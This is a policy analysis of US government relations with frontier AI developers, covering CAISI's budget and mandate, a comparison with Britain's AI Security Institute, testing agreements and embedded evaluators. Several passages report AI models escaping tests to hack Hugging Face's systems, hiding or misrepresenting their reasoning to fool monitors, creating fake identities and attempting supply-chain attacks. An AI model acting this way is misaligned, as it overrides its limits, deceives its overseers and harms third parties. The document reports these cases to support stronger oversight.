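# How governments should change the way they work with frontier AI developers: the United States and others

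## How the US government and frontier AI developers deal with each other now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Each model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Computers adjust these numbers during training on text, images and code until the model can write software, answer questions or carry out long tasks by itself. Training takes so much computing power, or compute, that few organisations can pay for it. The companies that do are called frontier developers. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead, and Meta and xAI also compete. Most of them keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Some developers instead publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once a model is published this way, neither the company nor a government can recall it.

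Companies, rather than universities or state laboratories, do nearly all of this work. Industry accounts for over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Quartz, summarising the report, counted 50 notable American releases in 2025 against 30 from China, and put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion.

The companies have also grown more secretive as their models have improved. Stanford researchers found that the most capable systems are the least transparent. The United Nations University noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes and training time of some of their largest systems. Officials who rely on public sources can see the test scores a company chooses to publish, but not the size of its newest model or what its unreleased models can do.

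Unlike frontier AI, earlier strategic technologies in the United States were developed under government direction and with government money. In the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, the Army paid about $2 billion, owned the plants and laboratories, and decided who could know what. Private firms such as DuPont ran some of the sites as contractors. Congress then wrote this arrangement into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which placed fissionable material in federal ownership and information about weapons design under federal control. Early computing followed a similar pattern, with looser government control. The Army paid the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers, for calculating artillery tables. In the 1950s the Air Force paid IBM to make the computers for its SAGE air-defence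 network. Officials understood what they were buying because they wrote the specifications.

Federal agencies paid for much of the university research behind today's AI models, and the government still decides which foreign buyers may have the most advanced American chips. But the government did not commission the models, and companies did not have to explain to officials how the models worked before selling them to the public.

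### Five roles

A government can deal with frontier AI developers as a customer, tester, funder, regulator or owner. These roles differ in how much they cost, what officials learn from them, and what happens when a company refuses to cooperate.

When the US government buys AI, it can use the contract to ask for information or safeguards that no law requires. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Either side can also walk away, as the Pentagon and Anthropic showed in 2026 when they fell out over how the military could use the company's models.

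Testers examine a model to find out what it can do and how it fails. Doing this before the developer releases the model is called pre-deployment testing. The main civilian tester in the United States is CAISI, a small centre in the Commerce Department that has been officially abbreviated as CAISSI since autumn 2026. Its work has produced DualChem, a benchmark (a standard set of tests) for helping agencies judge how much risk a model poses in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, published the benchmark in October 2026. Testing of this kind depends on technical capacity, meaning the staff, computing power, secure facilities and access that let an agency judge a system for itself.

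The government funds research that companies would not do, or would not share. In July 2026 it pledged $5 billion for the use of AI in government-backed science (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). On the same day, the White House's senior science official said that total federal research funding would decline in 2027.

Regulation means rules backed by legal penalties. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, for example, licenses exports of advanced AI chips. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had lobbied for a larger budget for the bureau, welcomed a 25% increase to $235 million for fiscal 2026 and cited reports that underfunding had helped smugglers move controlled chips into China. Those rules cover chips, and no federal statute requires developers to submit new models for testing before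 release.

Ownership is the rarest of the five in American practice, but in August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. Nationalisation, in which the state takes full or partial ownership or control of a company, has so far only been proposed for frontier developers.

Officials usually hold several of these roles at once, and the roles can conflict. A department that depends on a model for its daily work has a reason to be lenient with the company that makes it, and testers who need a company's goodwill to get access have a reason not to disclose bad results.

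### From the pledges of 2023 to the AI Action Plan

The current relationship began in July 2023, when President Joe Biden announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to test their models for security risks before release, partly using outside experts, to share information about risks with government and each other, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. A company that broke these commitments faced embarrassment, but the commitments themselves included no penalties.

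Three months later Biden added a legal duty. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), dated 30 October, defined a class of "dual-use foundation models". These were models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests.

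Biden then used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence, to make companies report on the training of the largest such models and the results of their safety tests. This requirement did not give officials power to block a release. The same order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Biden also told the Energy Department to build tools for judging whether a model's outputs could create nuclear, biological or chemical threats.

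The Commerce Department founded the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The companies could have declined, since no act of Congress established the institute or required the agreements.

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, ending the reporting duty. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, calling for a strategy to secure American dominance in AI. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The new name left out the word "safety", but the access agreements and much of the institute's work continued.

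Trump's strategy appeared on 23 July 2025 as the AI Action Plan. It holds over 100 directives to federal agencies, by the count in Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), a law firm's summary, and its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Much of the plan concerns faster construction and fewer rules. Its drafters nonetheless gave CAISI a great deal to do:

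- evaluate frontier models for national security risks, together with their developers;
- look for security vulnerabilities and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems used in American infrastructure;
- examine Chinese models for Communist Party censorship and talking points;
- gather and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier projects;
- help write technical standards for high-security data centres;
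- lead planning, with NIST, for the response to AI incidents.

On the same day, Trump signed an order telling agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality first. His administration opposed regulating developers, but it used the government's position as a customer to set a standard for them.

Testing was voluntary for the companies under both presidents. The one binding duty lasted less than fifteen months, because a president can revoke a predecessor's order. Congress could have made the duty last by passing a law, but it did not. Any reform that an administration carries out alone has the same weakness, whichever party holds the White House.

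### The difference in scale

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports, from the company's share prospectus, that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the three months to 30 September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts CAISI's annual allocation at $10 million, less than Anthropic took in every 80 minutes, on average, during that quarter.

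Trump's budget request for fiscal 2027 would raise CAISI's funding by $16.053 million, to $27 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a staff briefing paper for a July hearing. About $11 million of the increase would go to evaluating American and foreign systems, and $5 million to research and to publishing evaluations of frontier models. The request would also support 34 new posts for AI work at NIST.

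| Item | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's spending commitments, mostly for computing | $895.4 billion | Future years | Nolan |
| Anthropic's revenue | $17 billion | July to September 2026 | Nolan |
| NIST, all programmes | $1.85 billion | Fiscal 2026 | House Science Committee |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | $235 million | Fiscal 2026 | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
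| NIST's AI programme | $56 million | Fiscal 2026 | House Science Committee |
| CAISI, as requested | $27 million | Fiscal 2027 | House Science Committee |
| CAISI, current allocation | $10 million | One year | ABC News |

The extra money has not arrived. When fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, Congress had passed only a stopgap law, which holds agencies at their 2026 funding levels until 11 December (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026). A separate bill to put CAISI into statute would authorise $20 million a year (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), but appropriators would still have to provide the money. Hardly anyone in office argues that CAISI's current funding is enough. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit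 from more resources", FedScoop reported.

Company revenue is a crude benchmark for CAISI's budget, because a testing body does not have to train models or serve millions of customers. The budget also excludes whatever the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department's laboratories spend on the same problems. The British government's AI Security Institute is a fairer comparison. It does similar work with about eight times the money, in a country with a smaller AI industry. By that measure, CAISI is small even for a government tester, and its resources look much too small for the duties in the Action Plan.

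But more money for CAISI would strengthen only one of the government's five roles. It would not give the government a right to see a model that a company chose to withhold, better contract terms, or a plan for an emergency. The United States therefore has to decide which roles to change, how to change them, and how much money, speed and freedom for the companies it is willing to give up.

### What happened in 2026

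- Late February: The Pentagon moves to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that can shut a supplier out of government work.
- April: CAISI's new director loses the job within days of his hiring.
- 2 June: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, in which he asks developers to share new models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release, as described by Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*.
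- 2 June: Two House members, Obernolte and Trahan (2026), in *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, set out draft legislation on frontier AI and on CAISI.
- 25 June: The House Science Committee advances the bill to put CAISI into statute.
- July: CAISI's next director resigns after three months, and the head of NIST steps in as acting director, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*.
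- August: Members of Congress begin asking why CAISI has stopped publishing its evaluations.
- 29 September: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pact, as reported by Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.
- 29 September: Trump orders federal officials to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage.
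- October: The White House sets up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the Director of National Intelligence.
- 12 October: News emerges of a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).
- 8 November: The Associated Press reports, citing two former officials, that the White House has asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

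## Finding out what the companies are building

All five of the government's roles depend on knowing what developers have built. Officials who are a year behind will test the wrong model, write contract terms for the wrong risks and plan for the wrong emergency. The companies hold most of this information and largely decide how much of it to share.

### What officials need to know

Governments most urgently need to know what new models can do before anyone outside the company uses them. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, its next model, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders could not have learned this from the products OpenAI was selling, and had to wait for the company to tell them.

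Officials also need to know how much of their own research the companies have handed over to AI, because if models help build their successors, new models could arrive faster than any agency can test them. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. That figure may overstate how much of the research AI is doing, since people may still have chosen which experiments to run.

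In August, the public evidence on whether automation had sped up progress was mixed. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, noted that Anthropic's recent Mythos models followed a steeper trend on the company's benchmarks, while Epoch AI, an independent research group, saw no acceleration in its own data. Company records could help settle the question, for example by showing how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed, but outsiders cannot see them.

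Model weights also need to be secure, because a thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. The Institute for Progress expects intelligence services, rival companies and AI agents to want the weights more as AI takes over research. It wants the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and CAISI to agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. The agencies would work with federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), private non-profits that work mainly for the government. Without such guidelines, officials have no agreed standard for judging whether a company's weights are safe.

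Finally, officials need to hear about failures. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed, within roughly a week of one another, that models under test had escaped and entered real computer systems without permission (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's agents hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Researchers later discovered that the agents had also built their own message board (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, but the Institute for Progress concluded that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the break-in.

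### Why public releases do not reveal it

On 24 November 2026 Axios published evidence that released models, which anyone can pay to test, are now a poor guide to what the companies have. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the strongest had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it to satisfy human monitors.

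OpenAI replied that it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts its own interests.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and the most worried employees may have been the most willing to talk. But Anthropic itself had already described an unreleased model, "Model 2", in an August report. It wrote that the model was noticeably better at many internal tasks and that the company was using it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release it. Axios added that the improvement was smaller than the one between two earlier Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos. If that account and the November one are both right, the gap between internal and public models widened during the autumn.

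Outsiders sometimes learn about these models, mostly when a company wants to publicize an achievement. A mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, working with a research version of Claude that the public cannot use, as Mills noted. The proof gave officials some evidence of the model's mathematical ability but none of its hacking ability.

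Mills reported that employees at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Safeguards triggered by a release would not apply to those models. For example, the 30-day review under Executive Order 14409 takes place just before wider release, so a model kept inside the company would not be reviewed.

### Testing agreements and briefings

CAISI's testing agreements are the US government's most direct source of information. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, joining OpenAI and Anthropic. Testers with access to a model can check what it can do instead of relying on its developer's claims, and government testers can also use classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that private evaluators lack.

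Cyber testing by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) turned up 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to Axios. They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

Testing a finished model shortly before release still misses a good deal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Many also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that testing shortly before release could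 not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

CAISI's agreements are voluntary, so a company can leave one, and a future commerce secretary could lose interest in them. A company can also weaken its agreement without leaving, by submitting the models it plans to sell but not the strongest ones it keeps in-house.

In an hour-long briefing, a company's researchers can explain what a tester would need weeks to work out, and they can describe models that do not exist yet. But officials hear only what the company has noticed and chosen to tell them. OpenAI first shared its decision to slow Astra with a news outlet, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It may have warned officials privately, but nothing in the public account suggests that it did.

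Congress can broaden its sources by calling witnesses who do not work for the developers. On 30 September 2026 Chris Painter, president of the non-profit evaluator METR, gave the Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face incident and on similar risks across the industry. But outside witnesses can tell senators only what the companies have let them see, and a company can close the briefing channel unannounced by saying less.

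### Employees who speak up

Employees know things that executives would prefer to leave out of a briefing. Mills heard from staff who feared that their leaders would choose profits over safety and no longer understood how severe the risks were. Fortune reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, wrote on social media in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

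Officials can use warnings like these to decide where to look, but the warnings seldom contain measurements, and an employee on one team may misjudge what another team is doing. Such warnings also tend to reach the public first. Both of these did, so officials without their own contacts learned of them at the same time as the companies' competitors.

Companies cannot shut this channel completely, but they can discourage its use by punishing people who talk or by limiting how many employees know about a project. California's SB 53 protects employees who reasonably believe their company's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, would strengthen protection for people who report security vulnerabilities, legal violations or dangers to the public. Congress has not passed it.

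### Evaluators inside the companies

The newest channel is to have outside evaluators work inside a developer, an approach that grew out of shorter exercises. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In a separate exercise published in late March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported similar results from a similar exercise at OpenAI.

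In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised permanent access for outside evaluators and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, likewise promised "employee level" access. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord, which includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describe what each company then did.

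| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | Like an employee's, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | On site, within a scope agreed for each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, and OpenAI can ask for delays |
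| Redaction | Anthropic can require it, and METR can disclose that it happened | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) focuses on the absence of a veto. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the power to redact as much weight as the absence of a veto, and the first results suggest that this was right.

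In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the assessment, METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR used its right to disclose the redactions and listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

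The arrangement still produced a finding that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. Officials who read the review cannot see most of the data behind that judgment.

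The missing data matters more because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Evaluators have to use their judgment, and other experts cannot check that judgment without seeing the evidence.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will check whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, or their successors', during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Apollo obtained the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, which should make it harder for OpenAI to present a partial check as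 a full one.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and found it plausible that OpenAI had met its commitment under the Accord, but he too concluded that it had fallen short of Altman's pledge.

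Some critics reject the whole idea. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written before Anthropic published its terms, argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR acknowledges the social ties, but its record suggests that they have not silenced it. In May, METR (2026) publicly found that an Anthropic report on automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic and OpenAI can dismiss their outside reviewers, while a bank cannot dismiss supervisors whose authority comes from the law.

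These evaluators do not work for the government, so officials see only the published version of their reports unless a company agrees to show them more. The Institute for Progress proposes letting CAISI place its own staff inside the companies, where they could follow major research projects, internal uses of models and attitudes to risk. This would help the government more than any published report, provided that CAISI had enough people to send.

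### The staff letter and the 23 recommendations

That proposal is one of 23 that the institute published in August 2026 in response to an open letter. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter rested on three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, full automation would pose serious risks, and having the option to pace it is a good response.

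The Institute for Progress found empirical support for the first claim and noted that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028. It thought the other two claims rested more on qualitative argument, but it could not rule them out. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version by the same team, Fist, Khan and colleagues admit they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, so they looked for measures worth taking even if the employees are wrong.

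Two of the 23 deal directly with transparency. The first asks companies to publish far more, voluntarily:

- how capable their internal models are, and what is driving progress;
- how well AI performs the separate tasks that make up AI research;
- how much of each company's research is already automated, including how it divides its compute and how often people review AI's work;
- how the company manages the risks, and what has gone wrong;
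- the documents that set out how its models should behave.

The second asks Congress to require disclosure of the last two items and to protect whistleblowers. The institute points to bills that would require companies to report on models they use only internally, including the FRONTIER Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act. It does not want a legal mandate for the more technical information.

The institute says its recommendations meet five criteria for low-regret policy. The transparency proposals do well on some and badly on others:

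- *Target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.* The legal duties come close, since they concern risk management and incidents. The voluntary list is much wider and takes in research staffing and training data, which matter only as indirect signs of danger.
- *Do not slow the spread of existing AI.* Both proposals pass easily. Neither makes a company wait before it sells anything.
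- *Cost little, or help anyway, if the feared risks never arrive.* Both pass. Reports of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems are useful however fast AI research becomes.
- *Do not penalise cautious companies.* A legal duty that covers every large American developer passes, at least within the United States. Voluntary publication does not. A company that discloses its methods and failures helps its rivals and invites bad headlines, while a secretive competitor pays nothing.
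- *Do not create a regulator that someone could misuse.* Public disclosure does well here, because it gives officials no new power over a company. Confidential reports are riskier, since an administration could use what it learns to favour one company over another.

The voluntary proposal's failure on the fourth test is serious because the companies' most useful information falls in the categories that the institute would leave to their discretion. Anthropic has given evaluators more access than OpenAI has, but even Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence on automated research. Peer pressure is unlikely to make its competitors disclose more. A better design would require every large developer to report a short list of these figures to the government in confidence, with a public summary. That would fit the institute's view that some sensitive information should go only to the government,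 though it would increase the danger described in the fifth criterion.

### Trade secrets, leaks and cost

Companies object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. The Institute for Progress replies that most frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand the general science. It argues that the public interest in knowing how far each company has automated its research outweighs commercial sensitivity, though it would let companies withhold recent breakthroughs that foreign rivals lack. This reply is persuasive for general measures of progress but weaker for the most revealing evidence, as the November redactions show. The practical answer for that evidence is to let a few officials read it without publishing it.

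Leaks are a more awkward problem, because every additional reader is a target for spies and criminals. The evaluator METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March and ran up charges. It also reported that attackers probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection left open by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. Anthropic and OpenAI reduce this risk by having evaluators work on site. Government staff could also work on site, so that the files stay at the company.

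The institute wants at least $84 million a year for CAISI, about three times the administration's request for fiscal 2027. It argues that the money would be well spent even if AI never automates its own research, because the government needs the same expertise to deal with other AI risks. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, has suggested $50 million to $100 million. Private donors already support work on this scale. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, seven times what CAISI receives in a year.

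### Signs that a channel has failed

Companies rarely announce that they have stopped sharing information, so officials have to watch for indirect signs:

- Officials learn of a new capability or a serious incident from the press, or from a company's blog on the day that everyone else reads it.
- Nobody in government can say how far a company's best internal model is ahead of the last one that CAISI tested.
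- A company submits every model that it sells and none of those that it keeps for its own research.
- Evaluators publish conclusions while the company redacts more and more of the evidence behind them.
- A company narrows an evaluator's access, or lets a pilot lapse, soon after a critical report. Apollo's four months at OpenAI should end in the spring of 2027, and the terms of any renewal will be an early test.
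- Employees with safety concerns go to reporters because they do not know whom in government to call, or do not trust that person to protect them.

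## Building a technical body inside government

The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to place its own staff inside frontier AI companies, but CAISI has only 20 to 30 full-time employees, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. These employees already test models, write standards and answer requests from other agencies.

To build a stronger technical body, a government has to decide what the body is for, what law protects it, which department houses it and how much it can spend. The government also has to decide how to hire and pay specialists, where to run dangerous tests, and who controls what the body publishes. Britain has made several of these choices differently from the United States, so comparing the two countries' institutes provides the best available evidence on which choices matter.

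### CAISI and UK AISI compared

Both governments announced their institutes in November 2023. Britain's grew out of an existing taskforce, which gave it a head start, and it hired faster. According to its early progress reports, UK AISI took on 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024 and had more than 30 by May. It now has over 100 technical staff, more than three times CAISI's entire workforce.

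UK AISI has £66 million a year, or about $89 million. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, and the Institute for Progress adds half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government computing. UK AISI's budget is about six times CAISI's funding with the loan and nearly nine times without it. Published comparisons differ because of the loan. The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, gave the British institute almost six times CAISI's funding. The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, so the larger ratio is now the better guide. The gap may grow, since Britain announced a further £120 million ($161 million) for its institute in October, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to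 guard against AI risks*.

The two institutes differ less in their access to models. Both rely on voluntary agreements with the large American developers, and neither can force a company to hand over a model. DSIT, the British ministry that houses UK AISI, reports that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

UK AISI publishes much more about American models. In 2026 it released evaluations of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on.

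Companies also credit UK AISI more often than CAISI. Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document describing the model's tests and risks. Transformer observed that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found.

Two system cards are a small sample, and CAISI may have given the companies findings that they did not publish. Its staff have found serious flaws before, including two new vulnerabilities in 2025 in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) reports that their demonstration attack got past the product's protections about half the time, and that OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI also employs Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment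 at OpenAI. The system cards are therefore better evidence that CAISI lacks people and visibility than that it lacks skill.

CAISI is weakest in its influence on decisions. In the summer of 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, which blocked access to them. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and its director was reportedly briefed on what it could do, but Transformer found that the outcome depended on a struggle among the president's advisers. By contrast, UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. When the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister on 29 November, his office published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

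The British government's influence is limited because it cannot order an American company to delay a model. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. If Parliament gave the institute power to punish developers, they might become less willing to show it their models voluntarily.

### Mandate, legal footing and home department

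CAISI has more tasks than it can do well. The America First Policy Institute lists 15 in the AI Action Plan alone, from testing for chemical and biological dangers to running a hackathon, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had already assigned others. A wide mandate gives many agencies a reason to support a small office, but it also means that the director must choose which tasks to neglect and that Congress cannot easily judge whether the office has succeeded.

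UK AISI has the narrower purpose of understanding the risks of advanced AI and finding ways to reduce them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes enlarging the American centre into a "CAISI+" that would also concentrate on large-scale risks. The centre would evaluate models, assess emergencies and fund research on keeping AI reliable and under control.

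The America First Policy Institute would keep the mandate broad but organise it into four roles:

- a technical team that other agencies can call on;
- a bridge between industry and government;
- an analysis unit that tracks the frontier and foreign competitors;
- a standards body.

The bridge would include a "front door" for companies that want help from government, including with deregulation. An office that campaigns for a company's interests will find it harder to report dangerous flaws in that company's model. The Commerce Department could keep testing separate by giving the job of helping companies to another office.

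CAISI also has no statute, though bills before Congress would provide one. That would make the centre harder to abolish and might reassure recruits that their jobs will last, but it would not by itself oblige the White House or the companies to listen. UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, yet it has lasted under three prime ministers and a change of governing party, helped by long-term funding commitments. CAISI needs legal protection more because it exists only by executive decision.

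Legal standing would do more for CAISI if it came with guaranteed access to senior officials. Under the Federation of American Scientists' plan, Congress would make CAISI's director the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. The director could submit warnings for the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior security officials. Congress would authorise the body for five years, with an outside review after three.

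The arguments about where to put the centre are more evenly balanced. CAISI is now part of NIST, which has a long record of neutral technical work and does not regulate AI companies. But NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote economic growth. Transformer reported that some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense Department. Energy has supercomputers and long experience with weapons secrets. The Defense Department understands military uses, but it buys AI from the companies that CAISI tests.

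The case for moving the centre soon is weak. A team of 30 could lose months adjusting to new managers, offices and security rules, and it can use the Department of Energy's laboratories by agreement without leaving NIST. A House bill proposes a study of the options, which is a sensible first step as long as Congress does not delay the centre's funding until the study is finished.

### What a larger centre would cost

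Three organisations have put a price on a stronger CAISI.

| Proposal | Annual cost | What the money would provide | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI+ | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | 80 to 150 technical staff and a highly secure computing facility | Federation of American Scientists |
| AI readiness plan | $50–100 million | The four roles above | America First Policy Institute |
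| "Limited" CAISI | $26 million | Basic evaluations and standards | Institute for Progress |
| "Equipped" CAISI | $84 million | Every task related to readiness in the AI Action Plan | Institute for Progress |

The Institute for Progress explains its estimate in the most detail. It estimated how many staff each of CAISI's tasks would need and what they would cost. Developing evaluations and standards would cost $24.6 million, and running evaluations and monitoring progress $13.7 million. Sharing findings and working with industry and foreign governments would cost $10.2 million, and bringing expertise into government $3.5 million. The other $32 million or so would pay for computing, contractors, support staff and overheads.

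On those figures, the administration's request of $27 million for fiscal 2027 would fund only the limited version. That centre could test new models for the most serious risks, but it could do little to help the intelligence agencies decide what to look for abroad. Officials prepared the request before Mythos and GPT-5.5 showed how quickly AI models were getting better at hacking.

The three organisations' larger estimates overlap between $67 million and $100 million a year, even though their politics differ. The estimates are not fully independent, since each organisation used UK AISI as a comparison. The Institute for Progress also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the total government budget. That figure is a poor target, because testing a model costs a large country about the same as a small one.

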